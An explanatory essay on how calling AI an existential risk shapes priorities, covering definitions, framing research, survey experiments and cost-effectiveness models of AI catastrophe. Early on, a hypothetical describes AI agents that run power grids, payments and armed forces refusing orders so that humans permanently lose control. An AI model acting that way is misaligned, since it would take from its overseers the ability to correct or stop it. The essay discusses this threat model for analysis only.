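# How framing AI as an existential risk affects priorities and public discourse

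## What does it mean to frame AI as an existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in 2002, and his list of such risks included badly programmed artificial intelligence, nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids. Public debate about AI as an existential risk grew rapidly much later, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

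The extinction version became widely known through a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Leading AI scientists and company chiefs signed it, agreeing that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, quote the statement as a prominent case of what they call the existential risk narrative. They contrast it with a narrative about harms that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. People who put forward this second narrative often argue that talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from demonstrated harms and that it suits the technology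 companies. Hoes and Gilardi call the first claim the distraction hypothesis.

Whether framing AI as an existential risk affects priorities and public discourse is largely a question of fact, but the answer depends on what people claim when they call AI an existential risk, how else they could have described it, and which changes in an audience or a government would count as effects of the framing.

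### Existential risk and extinction risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. He calls risks that are both global and terminal existential. "Terminal" includes some fates other than death, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a people. An existential disaster would therefore either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom names four possible forms. A bang is sudden extinction. The other three need not kill everyone: in a crunch, human life continues but can never develop much further; a shriek is an advanced civilisation of a very narrow and undesirable kind; and a whimper is one that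 slowly loses everything we value.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced the nicknames with four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation (humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismal and irreparable) and subsequent ruination (humanity does well at first but then permanently ruins its prospects). He noted that most earlier discussion had covered only extinction, although the other three could be about as bad. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives the shortest definition, that existential risks "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord explains that this can happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out.

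Existential risk is broader than extinction risk, the risk that every human dies. Suppose governments hand their power grids, payment systems and much of their armed forces to AI agents, programs that plan and act by themselves towards a goal. The engineers who could run these systems by hand retire. One day the agents stop taking orders, and no person can ever make them obey again. Nobody has died, but humans have permanently lost the power to decide how they live, what they build and whether to try something different. If the world they are stuck in is a poor one, this is an existential catastrophe in both Bostrom's and Ord's sense. In Bostrom's own AI example from 2002, humans go extinct, including the person who gave a superintelligent machine a mathematical problem, because the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to solve it.

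The "if" in the example matters because whether humans have lost their prospects depends on a view of what those prospects were worth, whereas anyone can in principle check whether humans are extinct. Bostrom says openly that the seriousness of a risk depends on a standard of evaluation. If the agents kept everyone healthy and comfortable for a million years, some people would call that a catastrophe and others an acceptable outcome.

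The requirement of permanence excludes many disasters that people would ordinarily call "existential". Bostrom classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, as an endurable risk, and adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Ord likewise excludes new dark ages, "terrible though they would be". By the same standard, an AI disaster that killed a hundred million people would not count as existential if the survivors could recover. A listener who takes "existential" to mean "very bad" will misunderstand the speaker, and may also feel that the speaker is belittling wars and famines.

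The term also doesn't specify how likely the catastrophe is. Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because there was some concern at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom judges risk by the probability that people could reasonably assign with the knowledge they had. In the AI debate, a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is informally called p(doom). Hoes and Gilardi connect the name with a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was 5 per cent for outcomes such as human extinction. Someone whose p(doom) is 1 per cent and someone whose p(doom) is 60 per cent can both call AI an existential risk while disagreeing about most of the implications.

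Even the word "humanity" is ambiguous. Bostrom uses it to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a species that had altered itself beyond recognition need not have suffered a catastrophe. Ord, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, similarly says that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of other animals or of successors to *Homo sapiens*. Read literally, these definitions leave it unclear whether an AI takeover that killed every human but left a flourishing machine civilisation would be an existential catastrophe, though a newspaper reader would have no doubt that it was. Philosophers have not settled the definition of catastrophe either. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the term should refer to what actually happens or to the outlook at the time, and whether what is lost is potential or expected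 value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If AI agents took over and a lucky revolt unseated them after three hundred years, the answer would determine whether a catastrophe had ever occurred.

### Frames, and two ways to test them

To call AI an existential risk is to make a claim and to choose one description where others would fit the same facts. Communication scholars call this choice of words and emphasis a frame, and most of them start from the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993). Entman writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is American foreign news during the cold war, in which reporters identified civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic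 aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy.

A text need not do all four, and the 2023 statement does about half. It defines a problem, extinction, and ranks its importance. It gives the cause only as "from AI", without mentioning who builds AI or why. Its remedy, "mitigating", could cover anything from more laboratory research to a ban. The statement was presumably easier to sign because it committed nobody to a specific measure.

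Entman argues that what a speaker omits matters as much as what they include, because drawing attention to one aspect of an issue draws it away from others. The distraction hypothesis applies this point to AI. But Entman also warns that a frame in a text may not influence its audience, since readers bring their own ideas to what they read. Researchers therefore have to measure influence, which they do with two quite different kinds of comparison.

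Equivalence framing changes the wording but not the facts. In the classic example, which Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two per cent of the people who read this version chose the certain option. Others read that 400 people would die under the certain option, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent chose it.

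In emphasis framing, speakers influence opinion by choosing which considerations to raise. Entman cites survey work in which most people supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) cites an earlier review which found that about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments were emphasis frames. Most experiments on AI also use emphasis frames. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, gave some people headlines about existential threats and others headlines about present harms, so the two groups read about different subjects. An equivalence test would describe the same risk in two ways, such as "a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe" and "a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one", but people rarely argue about AI in such pairs in public.

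This affects how we should interpret a result. In the disease problem, the second wording gave people no new information, so the fifty-point swing looks like a weakness in human judgement. But a person who becomes more worried after reading five headlines about extinction may have met an argument for the first time. Brugman explains that some scholars therefore find the effects of emphasis frames hard to distinguish from those of agenda setting (the media's influence on which issues people think important) and priming (bringing a consideration to mind so that it affects the next judgement). Some of them would drop emphasis frames from research. She also gives the reply that equivalent sentences are not always equivalent in practice, because a politician who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy has probably revealed that she backs it too, and that real politicians and journalists do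 compete by stressing different things. For AI the reply seems stronger than the objection, since the dispute is about which dangers deserve mention at all. But this also means that a "framing effect" in an AI study, a change in judgement or behaviour caused by the frame, doesn't prove that anyone was misled.

### The vocabularies in use

In the earlier example, people hand control of grids, payments and weapons to AI agents. If the outcome were still open, seven speakers might describe the handover as follows.

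| Vocabulary | What a speaker might say | What comes to the front |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "These agents could end up killing every one of us." | The survival of the species |
| Expected value | "Even a small chance of losing control for good outweighs almost any ordinary loss." | The size of the stakes, weighted by probability |
| Risk factor | "The handover won't ruin us by itself, but it makes it likelier that something else will." | Conditions that raise the probability of a catastrophe |
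| Cost-effectiveness | "A million pounds spent on manual overrides buys more safety than a million spent on flood walls." | The good done per unit of money |
| Present harms | "The payment agents are freezing poor people's accounts today, and nobody picks up the phone." | Identifiable people and those responsible |
| Security | "An enemy who got into these agents could switch off the country." | Adversaries, theft and sabotage |
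| Normal technology | "Operators will adopt these agents slowly, as factories did electric motors, and inspectors and courts can deal with the faults." | Continuity with earlier machines |

The last of these names comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay presents AI as a tool that will spread through the economy over decades and that people can keep under control.

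A person could accept most of these sentences at once. The payment agents may be freezing accounts today and also be a weak point in a war; the two descriptions compete for attention, but both can be true. Hoes and Gilardi likewise observe that existential and immediate risks do not exclude each other, although they often appear as rivals in public debate. The speaker of the normal-technology sentence, however, disagrees with the extinction speaker about how fast the agents will spread and whether people will still be able to correct them, and a change of emphasis will not resolve that disagreement.

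The speakers also disagree about remedies. Someone who fears extinction may want nobody to build such agents, while someone who thinks in terms of security may want their own country to build them first and then guard them like missiles. Both regard the agents as extremely dangerous, so an audience that has learned only that AI is dangerous could support either remedy. The expected-value and cost-effectiveness speakers both rank unlike things, such as a lost future and a flood, on one scale. Someone who speaks up for the people with frozen accounts need not do that, and may well object to it.

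Scholars had already complained before ChatGPT that the range of stories about AI was narrow. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020, who said that public stories presented AI as either a threat or a miracle cure. The stories about threat were either "existentially spectacular", with machines that surpass and overpower us, or about danger to one's own job and safety. The interviewees said that stories were missing about everyday matters, such as care for the elderly, cooking and heating, and about what people might actually want from the technology. Chubb and colleagues note that they studied experts' beliefs about the stories in circulation and did not count the stories themselves.

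### From a headline to a decision

A headline about AI and extinction may affect a voter in several ways. She may notice it and read on (attention), come to think that AI could more probably cause extinction or that this would be more serious (belief), or worry about it (concern). She may also start to rank AI above issues such as housing or crime, which pollsters call a rise in salience, though Entman uses "salience" to mean how noticeable a piece of information is. She may tell an interviewer that she favours a licensing law (policy support), or sign a petition or ring her representative (action). Finally, institutions may change their decisions. A parliament may pass the law, a company may delay a product, or a foundation may move its grants.

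The effect can fade between any two of these points. A person can believe that AI might end humanity and feel little concern, because the event seems remote or because nothing she does would alter it. On a questionnaire she can say she is "very concerned" about ten things in a row, but in a ranking she has to put some of them lower. People who give AI risk high priority may still want different policies, as the extinction and security speakers show. Ticking "support" for a policy is also easier than phoning a legislator, which takes time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. Even a thousand calls may influence legislators less than a budget deadline or a well-connected lobbyist. If a study finds only that more people believe in the risk, whatever an advocate or a critic infers from it about legislation is a guess until someone measures the later steps.

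Public opinion that doesn't shift early on may still shift later. People can also act without changing their minds, as when they sign a petition because a friend asked them to. More importantly, officials and executives read the statements themselves and can act without any shift in public opinion. Entman describes a similar effect in the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991. News coverage offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war likely later. People who argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait got little coverage, so the idea won few adherents and leaders felt no pressure to consider it, without anyone having to persuade the public that it was a bad idea. If talk of extinction crowds present harms off the agenda of a summit or a committee in the same way, a survey of ordinary citizens could miss the effect completely.

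Surveys about AI risk can measure several different things. In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They later realised that the answers might mix up how probable people thought a harm was with how bad they thought it would be, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the next two studies. They also distinguished supporting a petition on responsible AI from signing one. Readers can't tell which of these a researcher measured if a press report only uses the word "concern".

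The standard tool for the early steps is the randomised survey experiment, and the design of Hoes and Gilardi is typical. They recruited 10,800 people across three studies through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to answer questionnaires, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about existential threats from AI, another read five about immediate dangers, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then answered the same questions. Because assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, temperament and prior knowledge of AI, as well as in traits that no one thought to ask about. If their average answers differ by more than chance would readily produce, the headlines are the likely cause. A poll cannot establish cause in this way, because if people who read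 a lot about extinction are more worried, the reading may have made them worried or the worry may have led them to read.

Randomisation evens out differences between people but not between texts. If the extinction headlines had also been better written, Hoes and Gilardi could not have separated the effect of the subject from the effect of the prose, so they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Comparing the extinction group with the control group shows the effect of reading such headlines instead of nothing, while comparing it with the immediate-dangers group shows the effect of reading about one danger instead of the other. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual significance threshold of one in twenty, three or four of these would appear to succeed by chance even if headlines had no effect, so the researchers report adjusted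 significance values next to the raw ones.

Such an experiment measures how people respond to one short text when they are paid to read it carefully and answer within minutes. Months of coverage, with opponents arguing back, may have a larger or smaller effect. The method can hardly be used for the last step, the effect on institutions, because researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to avoid the word "extinction" for a year. To learn how the word affected institutions, they have to rely on the historical record, in which many other things changed at the same time.

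## How do expected value and cost-effectiveness rank AI catastrophe against other problems?

A health minister can compare two malaria programmes by counting deaths, but there are no deaths to count from an AI catastrophe that may never happen. To rank it against malaria or flooding, people calculate the expected lives an action would save by multiplying the number of lives at stake by how much the action would lower the probability of losing them. Dividing that figure by the action's cost gives its cost-effectiveness, which lets a funder compare AI safety research with bed nets and flood walls. The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about whose lives to count, how much spending on safety would reduce the risk, and whether anyone can give a sensible probability for an unprecedented event.

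### Counting only people alive today

Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is not what anyone would pay to rescue a particular person. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that officials estimate the figure either by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation has published guidance on the figure since 1993. For 2021 it used $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

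The United States has about 330 million people, so an action that lowers the chance of AI killing all of them by one in a million saves 330 expected lives. A government that will spend $10 million to prevent one expected road death should, by the same standard, spend up to $3.3 billion on that action. This calculation leaves out people in other countries and everyone not yet born. But it doesn't show how to reduce the risk by one in a million, or whether that is possible.

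The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), builds a fuller model on the same yardstick. A typical person divides their income between consumption and lowering the risk. After about ten years AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the danger is over. The person should keep paying for safety until the next dollar would do as much good as ordinary consumption. Jones shows that the ratio of safety spending to consumption should then equal the product of three numbers:

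- the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent (he suggests at least 0.01);
- the risk itself (1 per cent);
- the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption (180, which is $10 million divided by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000).

The product is 1.8 per cent, so Jones suggests that it could be right to spend at least about that share of GDP.

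In the full model's baseline, money can remove at most half of the 1 per cent risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, leaving a risk of 0.75 per cent. Future generations are given no weight. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Adding a single future generation the size of the present one raises that to 29.5 per cent. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent and the removable share from nothing to all of it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, typically because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the lower bound of 1 per cent at more than $310 billion a year. He said he couldn't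 give the exact number, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

These results look too high given their starting assumption that a life is worth $10 million. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, this lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model counts the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If it counted the cost of all ten, even the first and most productive dollar in the baseline would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

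The lower bound of 1 per cent of GDP can still be right, but only if spending reduces the risk more than Jones's baseline assumptions imply. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $3.1 trillion, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Under the baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by about a third of that. The case for large spending therefore depends mostly on how much an extra dollar reduces the risk, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

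This kind of economics does not always favour caution. In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises an earlier paper about an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People whose satisfaction keeps rising appreciably with income should accept a 33 per cent chance of death for such growth. People who gain less satisfaction from extra income should accept 2 per cent or less. But if the AI also halved death rates from disease, even quite cautious people should accept about 25 per cent, because it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a more cautious result with a different model, in which a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to lower the risk of extinction. The planner would often prefer not to build AI that outperforms humans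 at all economically valuable work if the risk could not be eliminated. That preference can reverse if the benefits of growing richer have no upper limit.

Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life to assess a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from Ord's estimates, they put the chance that one of these three threats will cause such a catastrophe at about 17 per cent over a century, or 1.85 per cent over the next decade if the risk is constant. That gives an American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one during the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

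They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. This is still well above the cost, although they chose nearly every input to make the package harder to justify.

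The result depends heavily on the estimate that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a very large set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and find it plausible that the package meets it. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but admit that a full defence of even the lower figure would need more detail than they give. The case for the package is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On their own cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe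 by about one in 65,000, a modest requirement that is easier to argue about than a share of GDP.

### Who counts

Jones leaves future generations out of his baseline to show that his argument works without them. Many people who worry about extinction, however, think those generations matter most. A hypothetical comparison shows how much depends on whether they are counted.

Grant A spends $1 million on a health programme and saves 200 lives. Grant B spends $1 million on AI safety and lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, Grant B saves 8 expected lives, and Grant A is 25 times better. If 10 trillion people will live in the future provided humanity survives, and each counts as much as someone alive today, Grant B is worth 10,000 expected lives and is 50 times better than Grant A.

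| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected lives, counting 8 billion present people | 200 | 8 |
| Expected lives, counting 10 trillion future people | 200 | 10,000 |

The grants and the risk are the same in both rows. The ranking reverses at a population of 200 billion, so a donor only needs to decide whether to count more people than that to choose between the grants, and doesn't need a precise forecast of the future.

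The two totals also measure different kinds of loss. The 8 expected lives belong to people who would otherwise die. Nearly all of the 10,000 belong to people who would otherwise never exist, and so would not be deprived of anything. A donor who gives making a birth possible less weight than preventing a death, or no weight at all, would reduce the 10,000 accordingly. Others object to adding lives together at all and would reject both totals.

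Shulman and Thornley leave future people out for a political reason. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, they argue, then governments should accept extreme costs now for very small reductions in existential risk. For example, governments could cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would soon remove a government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the argument "overshoots", and that people who care about the distant future should ask governments only for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They expect such policies to reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme ones would.

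### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors seldom know how much a grant will lower a risk. Many therefore split cost-effectiveness into three factors that are easier to estimate, especially in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money. Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem solved by increasing the resources for it by a given percentage. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources, so it is high where others spend little. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar.

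Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, an expected loss of 80 million lives. Suppose also that increasing spending on the problem by 1 per cent would remove one ten-thousandth of the danger, the low value in Jones's rough calculation. If the world spends $100 million a year on the problem, a grant of $1 million increases spending by 1 per cent and saves an expected 8,000 lives, far more than Grant A. If the world already spends $10 billion a year on the same danger, the grant increases spending by 0.01 per cent and saves an expected 80 lives, fewer than Grant A.

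The claim that AI could kill everyone addresses only the problem's importance. Someone can accept it and still think the next million dollars should go elsewhere, either because plenty of people already work on AI risk or because nobody knows what would help. An advocate's figures also go out of date as a field grows, since the first few researchers probably take the most promising questions. Estimating the factors separately can also mislead people. A problem may be neglected because experts looked at it and found nothing useful to do, so a high score for neglectedness should then come with a low one for tractability.

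Bostrom proposed a rule, nicknamed maxipok, that avoids most of this estimation: maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If one plan gives humanity a 90.1 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe but leaves the next few generations poor, and another gives it a 90 per cent chance and leaves them rich, the rule favours the first. If the future is long enough, an extra tenth of a percentage point chance of reaching it outweighs several generations of poverty, so people can apply the rule without knowing whether the future holds 10 trillion people or a thousand times as many.

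Maxipok differs from the more familiar advice to choose the plan with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will remain whatever anyone does, so the worst case is always extinction. Bostrom observed that anyone who planned only for that case should enjoy the time left. He also called maxipok a rule of thumb and not an absolute principle, because people have moral aims besides avoiding existential catastrophe. Applied strictly, maxipok would give Grant A no credit for saving the 200 people unless their survival also made a catastrophe less likely.

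### A dangerous future is a short one

Bostrom's rule and the figure of 10,000 lives for Grant B both depend on humanity lasting a very long time once it has survived the present danger. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examines that assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He starts with a simple model he credits to Ord.

Let every century of human existence have the same value, *v*, and let humanity face the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries in all, including this one, just as a person who keeps rolling a die needs six rolls on average to get a six. Surviving this century is therefore worth *v*/*r*. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*.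 The value of the action is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If existential risk is the same every century, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century and someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth. Survival becomes 2 percentage points more likely and is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of one century's value. If the risk is only 0.2 per cent, survival is worth 500 centuries, but the same cut makes it only 0.02 percentage points more likely, so the gain is again a tenth of one century's value. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains no more than one century's value. That is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical value people usually get by multiplying a probability by the value of the whole future.

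In this model, cutting the risk by a fixed fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Cutting it by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high, because the future being saved is shorter. Taking one point off a 20 per cent risk gains a twentieth of a century, while taking one point off a 2 per cent risk gains half a century. People who expect a catastrophe tend to assume instead that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable.

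The result changes Grant B's score. Suppose that 10 billion people are born in each future century and that the risk stays at 20 per cent. Humanity can then expect about four more centuries after this one, or 40 billion more people. Adding the 8 billion now alive makes Grant B worth about 48 expected lives, so Grant A again scores higher. To get 10 trillion future people at the same birth rate, the donor has to assume about a thousand more centuries, which requires a risk of only about 0.1 per cent per century.

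Thorstad tests several assumptions that might support the larger figures. If each century is better than the last, for instance because more people live in it, prevention becomes more valuable, but much less so when the risk is high. If the risk is 20 per cent per century and value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains half of the present century's value. If value stays constant, cutting the same risk by a tenth in this century and every later one gains five-ninths of a century's value.

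The most effective reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Carl Sagan and, later, Ord suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to manage that power. If people survive this period, the risk may fall sharply and stay low, and getting through it would then secure a very long future. Thorstad calculates what cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain if the risk is 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period:

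| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the reply works only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces it each day for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be wiser to enjoy the time they have.

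He then doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how it would become wise enough to cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Rich societies may spend more on safety, but safety benefits every country, so each has reason to leave the cost to others. Settlements on other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but a machine that could take over the Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars too.

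But Thorstad sets aside the reason that matters most for AI, which is that some people think a well-designed superintelligence could itself end the time of perils, for instance by enabling a single authority to manage every other danger. He says that the question is too large for his paper. If AI could make the future safe, surviving its arrival would be worth a great deal, and the astronomical figures might be right. They would then depend on a forecast of what good AI can do as well as what bad AI can do. The forecast for good AI would have to be that risk falls below 1 per cent per century, because a fall to 1 per cent produces no astronomical figures in his table.

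None of this affects calculations that count only people alive today. If AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone this century, cutting that chance by a tenth protects more living people than cutting a 2 per cent chance by a tenth, however short humanity's future is. Someone very pessimistic about humanity's survival therefore has a stronger argument from present lives than from future ones. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the present generation alone.

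### Unknown probabilities

All of these calculations depend on a probability that nobody can observe. Growiec and Prettner report p(doom) estimates from well-known experts that range from 0 to almost 100 per cent. Shulman and Thornley concede that machine learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey were implausibly sensitive to small changes in wording. Critics can reasonably say that multiplying such a number by $10 million and by 330 million people makes a guess look like a measurement.

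The US Environmental Protection Agency raised a similar objection in January 2026, when it stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of cutting air pollution. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency explained that such figures had conveyed more certainty than was warranted, and said it would still estimate the cuts in emissions. The *New York Times* responded with a headline claiming that the agency now valued human life at "Zero Dollars". That was unfair to the agency's stated reason, but when officials list a rule's costs in dollars and leave the benefits blank, readers may well treat the blank as a zero. Refusing to estimate the risk from AI could likewise lead the people who set budgets to count it as zero.

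Shulman and Thornley answer that the estimates needn't be accurate, since it is often enough for a risk to exceed some low value. A government can work out the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a measure's cost, then ask whether the measure would achieve it, without first settling the probability of an AI catastrophe. For the $10 billion on AI in their package, that threshold is about one in 65,000. A sceptic of the spending has to argue that it would reduce the risk by less than that, not just that the probability of catastrophe is unknown.

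This is a good reply to doubts about the size of the risk, but a weaker one to doubts about the remedy. Few people could tell a measure that lowers the risk by one in 65,000 from one that lowers it by one in 6 million, and some measures may even raise it. Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids, which some people who worry about extinction oppose because others could use it to steer asteroids towards the Earth. Safety research could similarly raise the risk from AI if it made dangerous systems easier to sell. Jones's model excludes this possibility, since his simulations vary how much spending lowers the risk but never allow spending to raise it.

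Shulman and Thornley can partly avoid the difficulty for pandemics, because their pandemic measures would pay for themselves without any estimate of the chance of extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. There has been no AI disaster on that scale from which to calculate a similar figure, so the case for AI spending relies more heavily on judgement.

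### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Expected value would have a further problem even if everyone knew the probabilities, because a large enough payoff can make up for any probability, however small. In 2013 Bostrom suggested that at least 10 million billion people could still live on Earth if it stayed habitable for another billion years. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 expected lives, or fifty times as much as Grant A. A donor who followed this calculation would let 200 people die to fund a project that will almost certainly make no difference to anyone. If a sceptic argued that the true chance was a thousand times smaller, supporters could restore the project's lead by imagining a future with a thousand times as many people. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to accept such calculations whatever the conclusion.

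People who work on AI risk often reply that the probabilities in their argument are not tiny. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe is higher than many risks people insure against. A single donor's effect on the risk is tiny, but that is true of many shared efforts. If a million donors each lower the risk by one in a billion, together they lower it by 0.1 percentage points, as much as Shulman and Thornley claim for their whole package. This reply is fair where the contributions add up, but it doesn't support a project that would lower the risk by only one in a trillion even after everyone has contributed.

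Another option is to ignore any probability below a cut-off. This would rule out the one-in-a-trillion project, but any cut-off seems arbitrary and can exclude too much. With a cut-off of one in a million, each of the million donors would ignore the chance that their own contribution makes a difference and keep their money, even though the joint effort is worth making.

Counting only people now alive removes the problem more cleanly. It caps the stakes at 8 billion lives, however large the future might be, so a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk is worth less than a hundredth of a life. But it gives no weight to people who haven't been born yet, even if they will certainly exist. A government that buried poisonous waste in containers that would leak in 300 years could ignore everyone the leak would kill. Shulman and Thornley suggest a compromise in which governments also fund projects that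 mainly help distant generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, but only as far as living citizens are willing to pay for them.

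## What changes when AI harms are described as risk factors?

People who rank dangers by cost-effectiveness usually list AI, pandemics and nuclear war as separate causes. Many AI harms don't fit on such a list. A program that sends many people false medical advice won't end humanity, but it might leave a country less able to cope with a disease that could. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a condition an existential risk factor if it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens our ability to respond to one, even if it would never be a catastrophe itself. An existential security factor lowers that probability. Ord's examples include peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk, and he thinks education and prosperity may count too.

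Ord took the idea of a risk factor from public health. Public health researchers sort deaths by cause, such as cancer or heart attack, but they also ask how many deaths of all kinds would be prevented if nobody smoked. Ord similarly asks how much the total risk of catastrophe would fall if a given factor were removed.

### How much a factor contributes

Let *X* stand for an existential catastrophe and *f* for the level of some factor, and read Pr(*X* | *f*) as the probability of *X* given that level. The factor's contribution is the risk at today's level minus the risk at the lowest level the factor could have:

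Pr(*X* | *f* today) − Pr(*X* | *f* at its minimum).

Suppose the chance of catastrophe this century is 3 per cent if the great powers go to war with each other and 1 per cent if they don't, and the chance of such a war is 20 per cent. The total risk is then

(0.2 × 3%) + (0.8 × 1%) = 1.4%.

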